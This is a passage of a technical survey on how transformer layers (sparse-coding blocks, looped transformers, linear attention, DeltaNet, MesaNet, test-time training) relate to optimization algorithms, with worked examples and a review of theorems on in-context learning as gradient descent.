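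The first change widened the dictionary D to several times more atoms than a token has entries. The block now finds a sparse code A with two ISTA steps, starting from zero, and outputs DA, a reconstruction of the token. This raised the accuracy of a base-sized model from 68.5% to 73.8%. Replacing D in the output with a separate learned matrix B added 2.0 points, and a residual connection around the block brought the total gain to about 8 points. A larger model with smaller image patches reached 85.1%.

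Each change has a cost in the derivation. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the new block outputs a denoised version of the tokens that is suitable for sparse coding, and not the sparse codes themselves. The tokens that pass to the next layer therefore need not have few nonzero entries, which was the reason for the ISTA step. With a separate B, the output is no longer a reconstruction from the dictionary either. And if the block took one ISTA step instead of two, it would compute

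Z + B · ReLU(ηDᵀZ − ηλ)

where η is the step size. This is an ordinary feed-forward layer with a bias. The changes that restored the accuracy also brought the block back close to the standard design.

The textbook still describes such models as fully interpretable white boxes. Yang, Li and colleagues support a similar claim by showing that the tokens of larger CRATE-α models separate the objects in an image more cleanly. This separation is useful, but it does not measure whether the layers lower the objective.

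### Looped transformers trained on learning tasks

A looped transformer repeats the same step, as an iterative algorithm does, but learns that step in training. *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (2023) describes models that use examples in the prompt to learn linear functions, linear functions with few nonzero weights, decision trees and small two-layer neural networks. The training method assumes that if a model imitates a convergent algorithm, its predictions should improve or settle as it runs more loops. The looped models had fewer parameters than standard transformers and performed about as well. *Context Collapse* reports that they also matched much deeper networks with separate weights in each layer.

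The sparse linear task is close to the problem that LISTA solves, with the hidden weights as the code and the inputs in the prompt as the dictionary. But LISTA has one fixed dictionary D, so training can fit its matrices to D. The transformer gets a new dictionary with each prompt, so it has to compute with a matrix that it reads from the prompt and cannot store a shortcut such as a matrix W with WD = I.

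Good predictions from a looped model are evidence that one repeated step can solve these tasks, but they don't identify the step. For linear regression, Gatmiry and colleagues proved that the step in a trained looped model is preconditioned gradient descent, a result that *Context Collapse* summarizes. Decision trees are harder to explain as gradient descent. A tree's predictions jump as its thresholds move, so the tree itself has no useful gradient to follow, and the explanation would need to specify a smoother model that the loop fits instead.

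## Optimization across sequence positions in linear attention and test-time-training layers

In the networks described so far, the iterations run from one layer to the next. An optimization can also run along the sequence, inside a single layer. The layer keeps a matrix and updates it slightly at every token, so each token is one iteration, and even a one-layer model can perform thousands of iterations.

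### Fast weights

At position t, linear attention adds up the values of all the tokens so far, each weighted by the dot product of its key with the current query. Taking the query out of the sum gives

Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼ·qₜ) = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ) qₜ

The matrix in brackets doesn't depend on the query, so the layer can carry it along and forget the individual tokens. If Φₜ is this matrix after t tokens, then

Φₜ = Φₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, and the output is Φₜqₜ

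*Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers* (Irie, Yau and Gershman, 2025) describes this as two networks. A slow network, whose weights stay fixed after training, turns each token into a query, a key and a value. These program a fast network whose only weights are Φ, so the entries of Φ are called fast weights. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the idea of fast weights in the early 1990s.

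Φ stays the same size however long the text is, whereas softmax attention has to keep every past key and value and search through them at each new token. However, recall from Φ is less precise. If keys have 128 entries, at most 128 of them can be perpendicular to one another, and keys that aren't perpendicular interfere with each other's stored values.

### Predicting values from keys

Suppose the layer's job is to predict each value from its key. The error of the matrix Φ on the tokens so far is

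Lₜ(Φ) = ½ Σⱼ |vⱼ − Φkⱼ|²

This is linear regression, with keys as inputs and values as targets. As in Proposition 1, one gradient step of size one from Φ = 0 gives Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ, which is linear attention. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (Tumma, Loo and Rus, 2026) describes this as a single step of full-batch gradient descent, because every key-value pair so far contributes to it.

DeltaNet, which Schlag and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead takes one step per token on the error of the newest pair:

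Φₜ = Φₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Φₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

This update is the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. The slow network produces the step size βₜ for each token. The layer writes only the part of the value that Φ does not already predict. *DeltaTTT* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares the two layers by the weights at which they compute gradients. DeltaNet computes each token's gradient at the current weights, while linear attention computes every gradient at the starting weights, where Φ = 0.

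This example reuses the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), with 1 and 2 as keys, 2 and 4 as values, and a step size of 0.1. Linear attention adds 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2 and then 0.1 × 4 × 2 = 0.8. Φ is then 1, so the query 3 returns 3, as it did after the first layer of the hand-set construction. The delta rule also adds 0.2 first. It then predicts 0.4 for the second pair, finds an error of 3.6, and adds 0.1 × 3.6 × 2 = 0.72, so Φ is 0.92. After two tokens, the delta rule is no closer to the correct slope of 2, but it does better when the sequence repeats the two pairs. The last column of the table shows an exact solver with a small penalty of 0.25, which the next part explains.

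| Newest token | Linear attention | Delta rule | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| (2, 4) | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.905 |
| (1, 2) | 1.2 | 1.028 | 1.92 |
| (2, 4) | 2.0 | 1.417 | 1.951 |
| (1, 2) | 2.2 | 1.475 | 1.956 |
| (2, 4) | 3.0 | 1.685 | 1.967 |

Linear attention reaches 2 at the fourth token by coincidence and then overshoots, because a repeated pair adds the same amount whether or not Φ already predicts it. The delta rule reduces the error to 54% of its previous value on each pass through the two pairs. Many linear attention layers limit the growth of Φ with a forget gate, a number γₜ between 0 and 1 that multiplies Φ before each update.

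Linear attention can also be derived from an objective other than regression. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) starts from a Hopfield energy, −v·Φk. The gradient of this energy with respect to Φ is −vkᵀ whatever Φ is, so taking one step per token produces the same running sum. After t tokens, the layer can be described as taking either one step on a squared error or t steps on a Hopfield energy, and its outputs cannot show which description is right.

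### Solving the regression exactly

An example with one-dimensional keys doesn't show the problem of overlap. With two-dimensional keys, a layer might store the value 1 under the key (1, 0) and then the value 2 under the key (0.6, 0.8), with a step size of one. Both keys have length one, and their dot product is 0.6.

| Method | Φ | Value read with the first key (should be 1) | Value read with the second key (should be 2) |
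|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | (2.2, 1.6) | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Delta rule | (1.84, 1.12) | 1.84 | 2 |
| Exact solution | (1, 1.75) | 1 | 2 |

The delta rule stores the newest pair perfectly but damages the older one. Storing both correctly would take several passes over the two pairs.

The Mesa layer, which von Oswald and colleagues introduced in an earlier paper, uses the exact solution at every position. It minimizes the squared error over all the pairs so far, plus a penalty with strength Λ that keeps Φ small. The output is

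Gₜ(Hₜ + Λ)⁻¹qₜ, with Gₜ = γₜGₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ and Hₜ = γₜHₜ₋₁ + kₜkₜᵀ

A second gate, which scales how strongly each token writes, is omitted here. H is the curvature matrix of the regression, the counterpart of S = XᵀX in the Newton construction. The original layer updated the inverse directly with the Sherman–Morrison formula. This requires processing the tokens in order, which leaves most of a modern processor idle during training, and dividing the inverse by a small forget gate makes the calculation unstable.

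MesaNet keeps H itself and solves the equation (H + Λ)q* = q for each query with the conjugate gradient method. Each step moves to the lowest point along a search direction, then picks a new direction that doesn't undo the earlier progress. With 128-entry keys and exact arithmetic, the method would finish in at most 128 steps, and MesaNet uses 30 in training. Most of the computation in a step goes into multiplying H by a vector, which is a linear attention operation with keys in place of values, so the solver can reuse fast parallel code. The solver's iterations change the query, and the layer then applies G to the result, without ever computing the optimal Φ.

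The exact solution can also take the form of a delta rule. Without forgetting, and with H starting from Λ,

Φₜ = Φₜ₋₁ + (vₜ − Φₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀHₜ⁻¹

so each token triggers a Newton step, with the inverse curvature as preconditioner. Tumma and colleagues proved that linear attention and DeltaNet become the same layer once both use this exact preconditioner. In the two-key example with a vanishing penalty, the preconditioner changes the key used for writing the second pair from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.25). The write then affects only the direction that the first key doesn't use, and the first value stays at 1.

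Tumma and colleagues avoid the matrix inverse by keeping only the diagonal of H, which makes the two layers differ again. In the example, linear attention with rescaled queries gives 1.62 and 2.97 instead of 1 and 2, while the preconditioned delta rule still gives both values exactly because the first key happens to lie along an axis. To justify this approximation, they examined a pretrained DeltaNet model with 340 million parameters and found that the main directions of H lay fairly close to the axes. They report consistent gains over the unpreconditioned layers on synthetic recall tasks and on language modelling at 340 million and one billion parameters. MesaNet's solver uses the same diagonal rescaling of the query as its starting guess, so diagonally preconditioned linear attention is roughly a Mesa layer that stops before its first solver step.

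### Memories that are small neural networks

A test-time-training layer, designed by Yu Sun and colleagues, replaces the matrix Φ with a small neural network f_W, usually with two layers. It updates the network's weights by gradient descent on ½|f_W(k) − v|² as the text arrives. If f_W is linear, this is DeltaNet, whose update is linear in Φ and can therefore be computed exactly in parallel across many tokens. A nonlinear f_W can represent more, but each token's gradient depends nonlinearly on the weights that the previous tokens produced, which rules out this parallel computation. Most designs therefore process tokens in blocks and compute every gradient in a block using the weights from the block's start.

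Li and colleagues compared two ways of computing gradients for blocks of tokens in language models with about half a billion parameters, trained on 92.5 billion tokens. The serial model computed each block's gradient at the weights left by the previous blocks, as DeltaNet does with single tokens. The parallel model computed every gradient at the initial weights and summed them, as linear attention does. The parallel model scored 37.87 on average at retrieving a fact planted in texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and the serial model scored 28.25. This is surprising, since the serial model can correct earlier errors.

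That average combines three versions of the test, and the parallel model scored higher only on the easiest, 90.85 to 44.85. The serial model scored higher on the other two, 28.10 to 15.80 and 11.80 to 6.95. Training losses were nearly equal, at 1.990 for the serial model and 1.984 for the parallel one. This is evidence that serial updates don't reliably help a nonlinear memory, but it doesn't show that parallel updates are better in general.

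Li and colleagues suspect that a two-layer memory is hard to fit in one pass. They fitted a linear memory and a two-layer memory to keys and values from a pretrained attention model. After one pass, the linear memory could have the lower error, and the two-layer memory overtook it only after many more passes, by the sixteenth when the blocks were small. To address this, their DeltaTTT gives each layer of the memory its own regression. The first matrix A learns to predict the value from the key. A nonlinear function φ turns A's prediction into h = φ(Ak), and a second matrix B learns to predict the same value from h. Both matrices are updated token by token with the delta rule. On the same retrieval test, DeltaTTT scored 50.47, compared with 72.42 for full attention. Its training loss was 1.952, compared with 1.919 for full attention. In a different surrounding architecture, DeltaTTT only narrowly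 beat Gated DeltaNet (DeltaNet with a forget gate), 48.78 to 47.60.

*ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) keeps the joint regression and computes the token-by-token updates more accurately. It first guesses the gradients of the memory's hidden layer for the whole sequence at once. Given the guess, the weight changes become ordinary linear recurrences, which a processor can compute in parallel. The resulting weights produce better gradients, and the process repeats. The exact sequence of updates is a fixed point, meaning that a correct guess reproduces itself. With two rounds on 4,096 tokens, the method matched the accuracy of the older block approximation and ran the inner updates 32 times faster. A complete 340-million-parameter model trained 4.9 times faster. At 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, the models had lower perplexity and better recall than Gated DeltaNet.

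These results are compatible with the comparison by Li and colleagues, whose serial model used blocks of 512 tokens, so it computed most gradients without the latest updates. But ParaTTT's gain over Gated DeltaNet could come from the nonlinear memory, the exact updates or both, and the comparison with linear memories can't separate the two effects.

### Depth, position and solver steps

The hand-set construction performs one optimization step on a regression per layer. The layers in this section differ from that in various ways.

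| Layer | Steps on its regression after t tokens | Pairs used in one step |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 1 | all so far |
| DeltaNet | t | the newest |
| Test-time training with blocks of b tokens | t/b | the newest block |
| MesaNet | up to 30 solver steps for each query | all so far |

Each attention head in each layer also solves its own regression. Its fast weights start from zero or a learned value at the beginning of each sequence, and its keys and values come from its own projections of the residual stream. The second layer fits a new matrix to new data, shaped partly by the first layer's output and a feed-forward network, rather than refining the first layer's Φ. The largest MesaNet has 28 layers with 12 heads each, so on a sequence of 2,048 tokens it solves 28 × 12 × 2,048 = 688,128 separate systems of equations. Its 28 layers are not 28 iterations on any one of these systems.

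The weights of Proposition 1 are one setting in which successive layers continue a single regression. A stack of linear attention layers could learn something similar, but the architecture doesn't require it. Optimization along the sequence doesn't have to be designed in either, since Fu and colleagues found that trained LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, resemble online gradient descent on regression prompts.

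*Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shares one memory among all the layers, so what a deep layer writes can reach a shallow layer later in the text. The layers still do not perform successive optimization steps, because they all use the same weights while the model reads a chunk of 4,096 tokens. At the end of the chunk, the model adds up all the layers' gradients and makes one update, so extra layers only supply more data for that step. A text of 32,768 tokens has eight chunks, the last of which needs no update, so the memory changes seven times whether the model has 12 layers or 24.

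Sharing memory across layers raised the average score on a set of retrieval tests by 2.6 points, to 15.5, in a 124-million-parameter model and by 2.1 points, to 27.9, in a 760-million-parameter one. The comparison models had the same total memory and the same amount of memory in use per token, but divided the memory among the layers. The shared models got worse when layers were blocked from reading what other layers had written, so they did use information from other layers.

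### MesaNet on synthetic tasks and text

If regression is a good description of what a sequence layer should do, solving the regression better ought to help. MesaNet tests this directly by comparing language models that have the same training data, tokenizer and architecture except for the layer that mixes information between tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each model.

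Von Oswald and colleagues report strong results for small MesaNets on synthetic benchmarks, including inferring an artificial language from example strings, in line with the model's lead over other recurrent networks in recall. They also trained a two-layer MesaNet on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, using strings of up to 40 bits for training and up to 256 for testing. It solved the task perfectly once they let the forget gate be negative, which allows the memory to change sign each time it reads a 1. But a negative gate can leave the regression without a well-defined solution, so they also forced Λ to be at least 49. With a penalty that large, (H + Λ)⁻¹ hardly depends on the data, and the layer behaves almost like linear attention. MesaNet therefore solved parity by giving up most of its regression, which they call a bug rather than a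 feature.

The next table compares language models with about a billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens. The first column gives perplexity on government reports, where lower is better. The other columns give percent accuracy on long-context reasoning tasks, recalling facts from the prompt, and unscrambling words after 100 examples.

| Layer | Perplexity | Reasoning | Recall | Unscrambling |
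|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention with gates | 9.99 | 44.34 | 39.64 | 7.29 |
| DeltaNet | 10.02 | 43.86 | 40.46 | 7.93 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 9.88 | 44.84 | 39.54 | 8.90 |
| MesaNet | 9.80 | 45.03 | 41.79 | 10.10 |
| Softmax attention | 9.69 | 45.54 | 52.27 | 6.98 |

The exact solver beats the other recurrent layers in every column. Its gain over Gated DeltaNet, its closest relative, is less than 1% in perplexity and two points in recall. DeltaNet is a better regression solver than linear attention, but without a forget gate it does slightly worse on two of the four measures. Softmax attention is still more than ten points ahead in recall. A fixed-size matrix cannot hold everything in 2,048 tokens, however well its entries are chosen. The recurrent models mostly beat the transformer on the first 64 tokens of a sequence, and MesaNet stayed ahead beyond 512 tokens, but the transformer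 later overtook all of them.

MesaNet also shows how many solver steps a trained model needs. Reducing the number of steps uniformly hurt performance most on late tokens. Stopping each solve once it was accurate enough matched the results of 30 steps while using about nine on average. In nearly every layer, one or two heads had a condition number that grew with the length of the text, while the others needed few steps throughout. The heads that needed the most steps often had forget gates close to one. MesaNet is a clear example of a network in which the amount of optimization varies with the input, though its designers built in the solver.

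Tumma and colleagues describe the conjugate gradient method as prone to instability in training, whereas von Oswald and colleagues report few instabilities, but only with several precautions. They kept Λ above 0.25 and capped the forget gate slightly below one, because long runs of a repeated token, common in code, made the equations hard to solve.

### Whether regression is the right objective

The designers build a regression into the layer, and training determines which regressions the network solves by setting the projections that produce the keys and values. A better solver helps only if lower error on this objective improves next-token prediction, and there are several reasons to doubt that it always does.

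Suppose a text gives the key 1 the value 2 and later the value 5. The delta rule with a step size of one stores 5, which is usually what a reader wants when a fact has been corrected. The least-squares solution is the average, 3.5, without forgetting, and 4 with a forget gate of 0.5. The best answer depends on how much weight old pairs should have, and solving the regression exactly does not determine that weight. Results for the original Mesa layer, which could not use forget gates, support this. At 400 million parameters, its perplexity was about 23% higher than that of the new layer, although it also solved its regression exactly.

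Step sizes that are bad for optimization can also be useful. With a key of length one, a delta-rule step of size β multiplies the remaining error by 1 − β, so β = 1 removes the error and larger values overshoot. Irie and colleagues note that some DeltaNet models allow β up to 2 because overshooting helps them keep track of a changing state. If the value is zero and β = 2, the stored number flips its sign every time the key appears. The error never shrinks, but the layer computes parity, because the sign shows whether the key has appeared an odd or even number of times. The memory updates of Cai and colleagues increase the dot product between the memory's prediction and the value, instead of reducing a squared error.

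*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) changed the objective to the model's own next-token loss. The model is a transformer whose attention covers only the last 8,000 or so tokens. After about every 1,000 tokens, it takes a gradient step on this loss, updating the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of its blocks. Gradients from the output pass back through all of these blocks, so each step trains many layers together. The inner optimization iterates only over sequence position, and depth is part of the model it trains.

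Tandon and colleagues reached this design from a test-time-training model with separate key–value regressions, and compared versions at 760 million parameters. Attention over the recent window alone gave a loss of 2.827. Adding key–value regressions in every layer lowered it to 2.818, and simplifying that model gave 2.819. Switching to the next-token loss lowered it to 2.806, and updating fewer, larger layers gave 2.805. They treat differences of 0.001 as noise, so the change of objective lowered the loss more than adding the regressions had. In models with three billion parameters, the new method's loss improved with context length in the same way as full attention's, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times faster than full attention.

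Their smallest experiment shows that the initial weights matter too. They removed all attention from a transformer, leaving it no memory except the gradient steps it takes while reading. When they trained its initial weights in the usual way, the steps helped only slightly. When they trained the weights to give good predictions after the steps, the model did almost as well as one with full attention on sequences of 128 tokens. The inner optimizer was the same in both cases, but in the second the outer training had prepared the weights for it. Layers such as DeltaNet and MesaNet also rely on outer training to learn keys and values that suit their inner optimizer.

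## Proofs about which algorithm training finds

Unlike DeltaNet and MesaNet, an ordinary transformer has no built-in optimizer, so training would have to produce one. Researchers have proved several theorems about whether it does, in networks small enough to analyse exactly.

These theorems treat the training loss as a function of the transformer's weights. This loss, called the population loss, is the squared error of the network's prediction averaged over random regression tasks with n examples each. The in-context loss, by contrast, is defined for a single prompt. Some theorems identify the global minimum, the weights with the lowest population loss. Others identify critical points, where the gradient is zero. These include minima but also saddle points, where the loss still decreases in some direction. The strongest theorems prove that training converges to particular weights.

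### The best single layer

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, found the global minimum for one layer of linear attention. Their inputs come from a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix C, the entries of w are independent standard Gaussians, and the targets have no noise. Each token holds an input together with its target. With the best weights, the layer predicts

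ŷ = xᵀA · (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

This is one step of gradient descent on the in-context loss from w = 0, with A as the preconditioner.

The form of this prediction follows from the architecture. Linear attention multiplies token entries together, so it can combine the examples only through the sums of xᵢxᵢᵀ, yᵢxᵢ and yᵢ². Replacing w by −w changes the sign of every target and of the correct answer, but the only one of these sums that changes sign is Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. The other two sums cannot help predict the answer and on average only add error. The best layer therefore multiplies Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ by some matrix, and the main content of the theorem is the value of that matrix.

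To find A, let H = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, the curvature matrix of the in-context loss for one prompt. Because yᵢ = w·xᵢ, the layer predicts xᵀAHw, and the correct answer is xᵀw. The average squared error is lowest when A·E[H²] = E[H], where E denotes the average over prompts. If H were the same in every prompt, it would equal C, and A would be C⁻¹. But H varies, which raises E[H²] above C² and makes the best A smaller. For Gaussian inputs,

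A = ((1 + 1/n)C + (t/n)I)⁻¹

where t is the sum of the variances of the input's entries.

The preconditioner thus depends on both the spread of the inputs and the length of the prompts. Suppose x has two independent entries with variances 4 and 0.25. With 1,000 examples per prompt, A multiplies the two entries of the gradient by 0.25 and 3.93, close to the 0.25 and 4 in C⁻¹. With ten examples, the factors are 0.21 and 1.43. In a short prompt, the two entries correlate by chance, so the high-variance entry distorts the estimate for the low-variance one, and a factor of 4 would amplify the distortion. After training, A is the same for every prompt, whereas Newton's method would invert each prompt's own H.

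The best single layer is still a poor solver. With ten Gaussian examples in ten dimensions, A is 0.476 times the identity, and the layer's average squared error is 52% of the error from always predicting zero. Least squares would have zero error, since ten noise-free examples determine w.

In *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) added noise to the targets and proved that every global minimum computes one gradient step. They first rewrite the population loss as the distance between the layer's linear model and the ridge regression solution, which gives the best possible predictions on this data. The layer cannot compute that solution because it requires a matrix inverse. When the inputs have equal variance in every direction, rotating them all produces an equally likely task, so the best layer treats every direction alike,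 and the closest it can get is a fixed multiple of Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. For inputs with unequal variances, the preconditioner is C⁻¹ times the learning rate. The extra term in Ahn's formula disappears because Mahankali and colleagues give w the covariance C⁻¹, so low-variance inputs tend to have larger weights and every direction contributes equally to the target.

Mahankali and colleagues also replaced the linear tasks with random nonlinear functions, such as neural networks with random weights. If rotating the inputs or reversing the function's sign gives an equally likely function, the best layer still takes one gradient step on linear regression, and only the learning rate can change. They suggest that the architecture prevents the layer from using more complex structure in the targets. Finding a gradient step in such a layer is weak evidence about which task it has learned, because many tasks lead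 to the same step.

### Training from a chosen starting point

The prediction of a single linear attention layer depends on a product of learned matrices, so the population loss is not convex, and training could in principle stop somewhere other than the global minimum. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reaches the minimum that Ahn and colleagues found.

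Zhang and colleagues' proof requires training to start from small query-key and value matrices. The query-key matrix must be zero outside the block that compares inputs, and the value matrix must be zero except for the entry that reads the target. The solution has zeros in the same places, so the theorem covers how training finds A, but not how it finds the pattern of zeros in Proposition 1. They leave other starting points for future work.

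Training fits the learning rate to the length of the training prompts, which limits the layer's accuracy on longer ones. After training on prompts of ten examples in ten dimensions, the layer has A equal to 0.476 times the identity. In a new prompt with a million examples, H is almost the identity, so the layer predicts about 48% of the correct value. Zhang and colleagues show that one part of the error shrinks like 1/M, where M is the length of the test prompt. Another part shrinks like 1/N², where N is the length of the training prompts, and adding test examples doesn't remove it.

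The layer predicts well on new tasks. If the targets are noisy, or are a nonlinear function of the inputs, its predictions approach those of the best linear model as the prompts get longer. With a long enough prompt, it also predicts well when the query comes from a different distribution than the examples.

A change in the distribution of the example inputs harms the predictions much more. If a layer has trained on long prompts whose inputs have variance 1, A is about 1. If every input in a new prompt is three times as large, H is 9, and the layer predicts nine times the correct value. Least squares would still be exact, because it computes the curvature from the prompt. Zhang and colleagues also trained the layer on prompts with varying input distributions. Training again reached a global minimum, but the layer remained sensitive to such changes. In their experiments, larger transformers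 with nonlinear layers handled them better, especially after varied training.

### Several layers, with separate or shared weights

For deeper networks, Ahn and colleagues first restrict the weights so that each layer changes the targets but not the inputs. Under this restriction, a network with L layers takes L steps of preconditioned gradient descent whatever its remaining weights are, so training determines only the preconditioners.

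The table shows how these choices interact for one-dimensional prompts with two examples, where the inputs and w are standard Gaussians. It lists the best learning rates and the mean squared error, which is 1 for a network that always predicts zero. The curvature H averages 1 but varies widely across prompts, and a step with learning rate a multiplies the remaining error by 1 − aH.

| Network | Learning rates | Mean squared error |
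|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| The same layer, applied twice | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 |
| One layer, optimized for two applications | 0.38, 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Two layers with separate weights | 0.21, 0.79 | 0.33 |

Applying the best single layer a second time does not lower the average error. H exceeds 4 in about 2% of prompts, and a second step with a rate of 0.5 increases the error on those prompts. If the two layers have separate weights, the network does best with one small step and one large one.

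For two layers and standard Gaussian data, Ahn and colleagues proved that, if the preconditioners are assumed to be symmetric, one global minimum performs two gradient steps with a separate learning rate for each input entry. For L layers, they proved a weaker result, that the gradient gets arbitrarily close to zero among weights whose preconditioners are all multiples of C⁻¹. It may never be exactly zero there, just as the slope of e⁻ᵃ approaches zero as a grows but never reaches it. The proof constructs a path through these weights that lowers the loss as fast as gradient flow would. Since the loss cannot fall below zero, the gradient must become arbitrarily small somewhere along the path.

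Training need not end at such a point. In the example, two equal rates of 0.38 are a critical point of the two-layer loss, but raising one rate and lowering the other reduces the loss, so the point is a saddle. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the loss can have several critical points, not all of which they have characterized. In their experiments with three layers, training reached the family in the theorem, with a loss near zero.

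When they also let each layer change the inputs, the critical points they identify no longer correspond to ordinary gradient descent. For inputs with equal variances, the network at these points runs GD++, a method from von Oswald and colleagues that also transforms the inputs at every step to lower their condition number. The conclusion that the layers perform gradient descent therefore depends partly on which weights the theorists hold at zero.

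Sharing one set of weights across all layers leaves a single matrix to analyse. Gatmiry and colleagues used this simplification in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) to study whether training finds multi-step gradient descent. According to *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025), the 2024 bound on the loss is no better than the loss of a single step, about d²/n. The 2025 paper improves the analysis, showing that at the global minimum two loops already beat one layer, and that the loss can become arbitrarily small once the number of loops grows in proportion to log d.

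*Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) bounds the error of a looped linear transformer after T steps. The bound is proportional to exp(−T/(2κ)), where κ is the condition number of the examples in the prompt. With κ = 10, cutting the bound tenfold takes about 46 loops, which is the slow rate of ordinary gradient descent. The result concerns what the network can compute, not what training finds.

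### Softmax attention and classification

Softmax makes these calculations much harder. As a first step away from linear attention, Ahn and colleagues analysed one layer with ReLU attention on standard Gaussian data. The best weights have the same form as before, but with a larger learning rate. For each query, the layer uses only the examples whose dot product with the query has a particular sign, about half of them.

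Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, turned to classification, where a model trains on the cross-entropy loss, as language models do. If yᵢ is a vector with a 1 for the class of example i and zeros elsewhere, then one gradient step from zero weights gives the class scores

(η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

which is the regression formula again. Replacing the dot product with a kernel gives a gradient step in a richer set of features. For inputs of length one, the exponential inside softmax is proportional to a Gaussian kernel, which decreases with the distance between two inputs. Softmax also divides by the sum of the weights, and Dragutinović and colleagues treat this division as part of the learning rate, which then varies with both the examples and the query.

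An ordinary gradient step produces one updated model for all queries, whereas the formula's learning rate depends on the query, so each query gets its own updated model. The formula can equally be read as a kernel smoother with its output multiplied by a constant, so its close match to the trained one-layer models does not favour either description. In the ablations, a kernel step with a fixed learning rate had nearly the same accuracy as softmax attention but a higher loss, so the division in softmax mainly improves how well the model's confidence is set.

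The paper proves only that suitable weights exist. Its evidence about training is experimental, and training did not always find the same solution. Some models attended to the most distant examples and ruled out those examples' classes instead of copying the labels of nearby ones.

Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, do prove convergence for softmax attention. Their labels are +1 or −1, depending on which side of a hidden plane the input lies. Each example token holds zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ, and a final token holds the current weight vector θ of a linear classifier. The in-context loss is

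L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−θ·zᵢ)

If the final token attends to the examples with scores −θ·zᵢ, the softmax average is

Σᵢ exp(−θ·zᵢ)zᵢ / Σᵢ exp(−θ·zᵢ) = −∇L(θ)/L(θ)

Adding a multiple of this average to θ is exactly one step of normalized gradient descent, which here means dividing the gradient by the loss.

Zhang and Cao then mathematically analyzed training one such layer to imitate a different algorithm, the plain gradient step θ − α∇L(θ). With zero initial weights, Gaussian inputs of variance σ², and at least on the order of d² examples, training converges at an exponential rate. The layer still learns normalized gradient descent, with a learning rate of about α·exp(σ²/2).

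The loss L of a random starting vector is roughly exp(σ²/2). In long prompts with many dimensions, L is close to this value for almost every starting vector, so the normalized step and the teacher's step are nearly equal during training. They differ when the trained layer is applied repeatedly and the loss falls. With σ = 1, the loss starts at about 1.65. By the time it has fallen to 0.0165, the trained layer takes steps 100 times longer than the teacher would from the same point.

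Zhang and Cao prove that training from zero adjusts only two numbers, and that every positive choice of the two gives normalized gradient descent, possibly on rescaled inputs. They suggest that transformers may "discover algorithmic mechanisms distinct from the supervising algorithm", but "discover" overstates the result, because the softmax denominator determines the algorithm before training starts. The theorem does show that a network supervised with one algorithm and trained to convergence can implement another. When the teacher has a form that the student can represent, training may recover it. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified layer whose attention depends only on token positions.

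The looped version of the trained layer also handles new input distributions better than the linear layer. After many loops, θ approaches the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin. That direction depends on the examples in the prompt, and multiplying all the inputs by three doesn't change it. Zhang and Cao prove that, for a wide class of distributions, the error in direction shrinks with more loops and more examples. However, they train only a single layer and add the loop afterwards.

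### Assumptions that language models violate

All the training and minimum theorems use the population loss, so they assume unlimited random tasks. Their other assumptions differ.

| Theorem | Network | Data | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues, one layer | linear attention | Gaussian inputs, no noise | a global minimum is one preconditioned step |
| Mahankali and colleagues | linear attention, one layer | Gaussian inputs, noisy targets | every global minimum is one step |
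| Zhang and colleagues | linear attention, one layer, special start | Gaussian inputs, no noise | gradient flow reaches a global minimum |
| Ahn and colleagues, two layers | linear attention, inputs fixed, symmetric preconditioners | standard Gaussian inputs, no noise | a global minimum is two steps |
| Ahn and colleagues, L layers | linear attention, many weights held at zero | Gaussian inputs, w with covariance C⁻¹ | some near-critical points are L steps |
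| *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* | looped linear attention | random linear regression | two or more loops beat one layer |
| Zhang and Cao | softmax attention, one layer, zero start | Gaussian inputs, noise-free classes, long prompts | training finds one normalized step |

The population loss is probably the least serious departure from practice, since developers train language models on enormous amounts of text. The restrictions on the weights matter more, because ordinary training does not hold blocks of weights at zero, and relaxing this restriction in Ahn's analysis changed the algorithm. Language models also use feed-forward layers and normalization, which all these networks leave out, and they do not receive each input and its label joined in one token.

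The hardest assumption to relax in these theorems is that all the training data come from one family of tasks with one known input distribution. The learned preconditioner depends on that distribution. Text mixes many kinds of task, most of which have no labelled examples and no hidden vector w.

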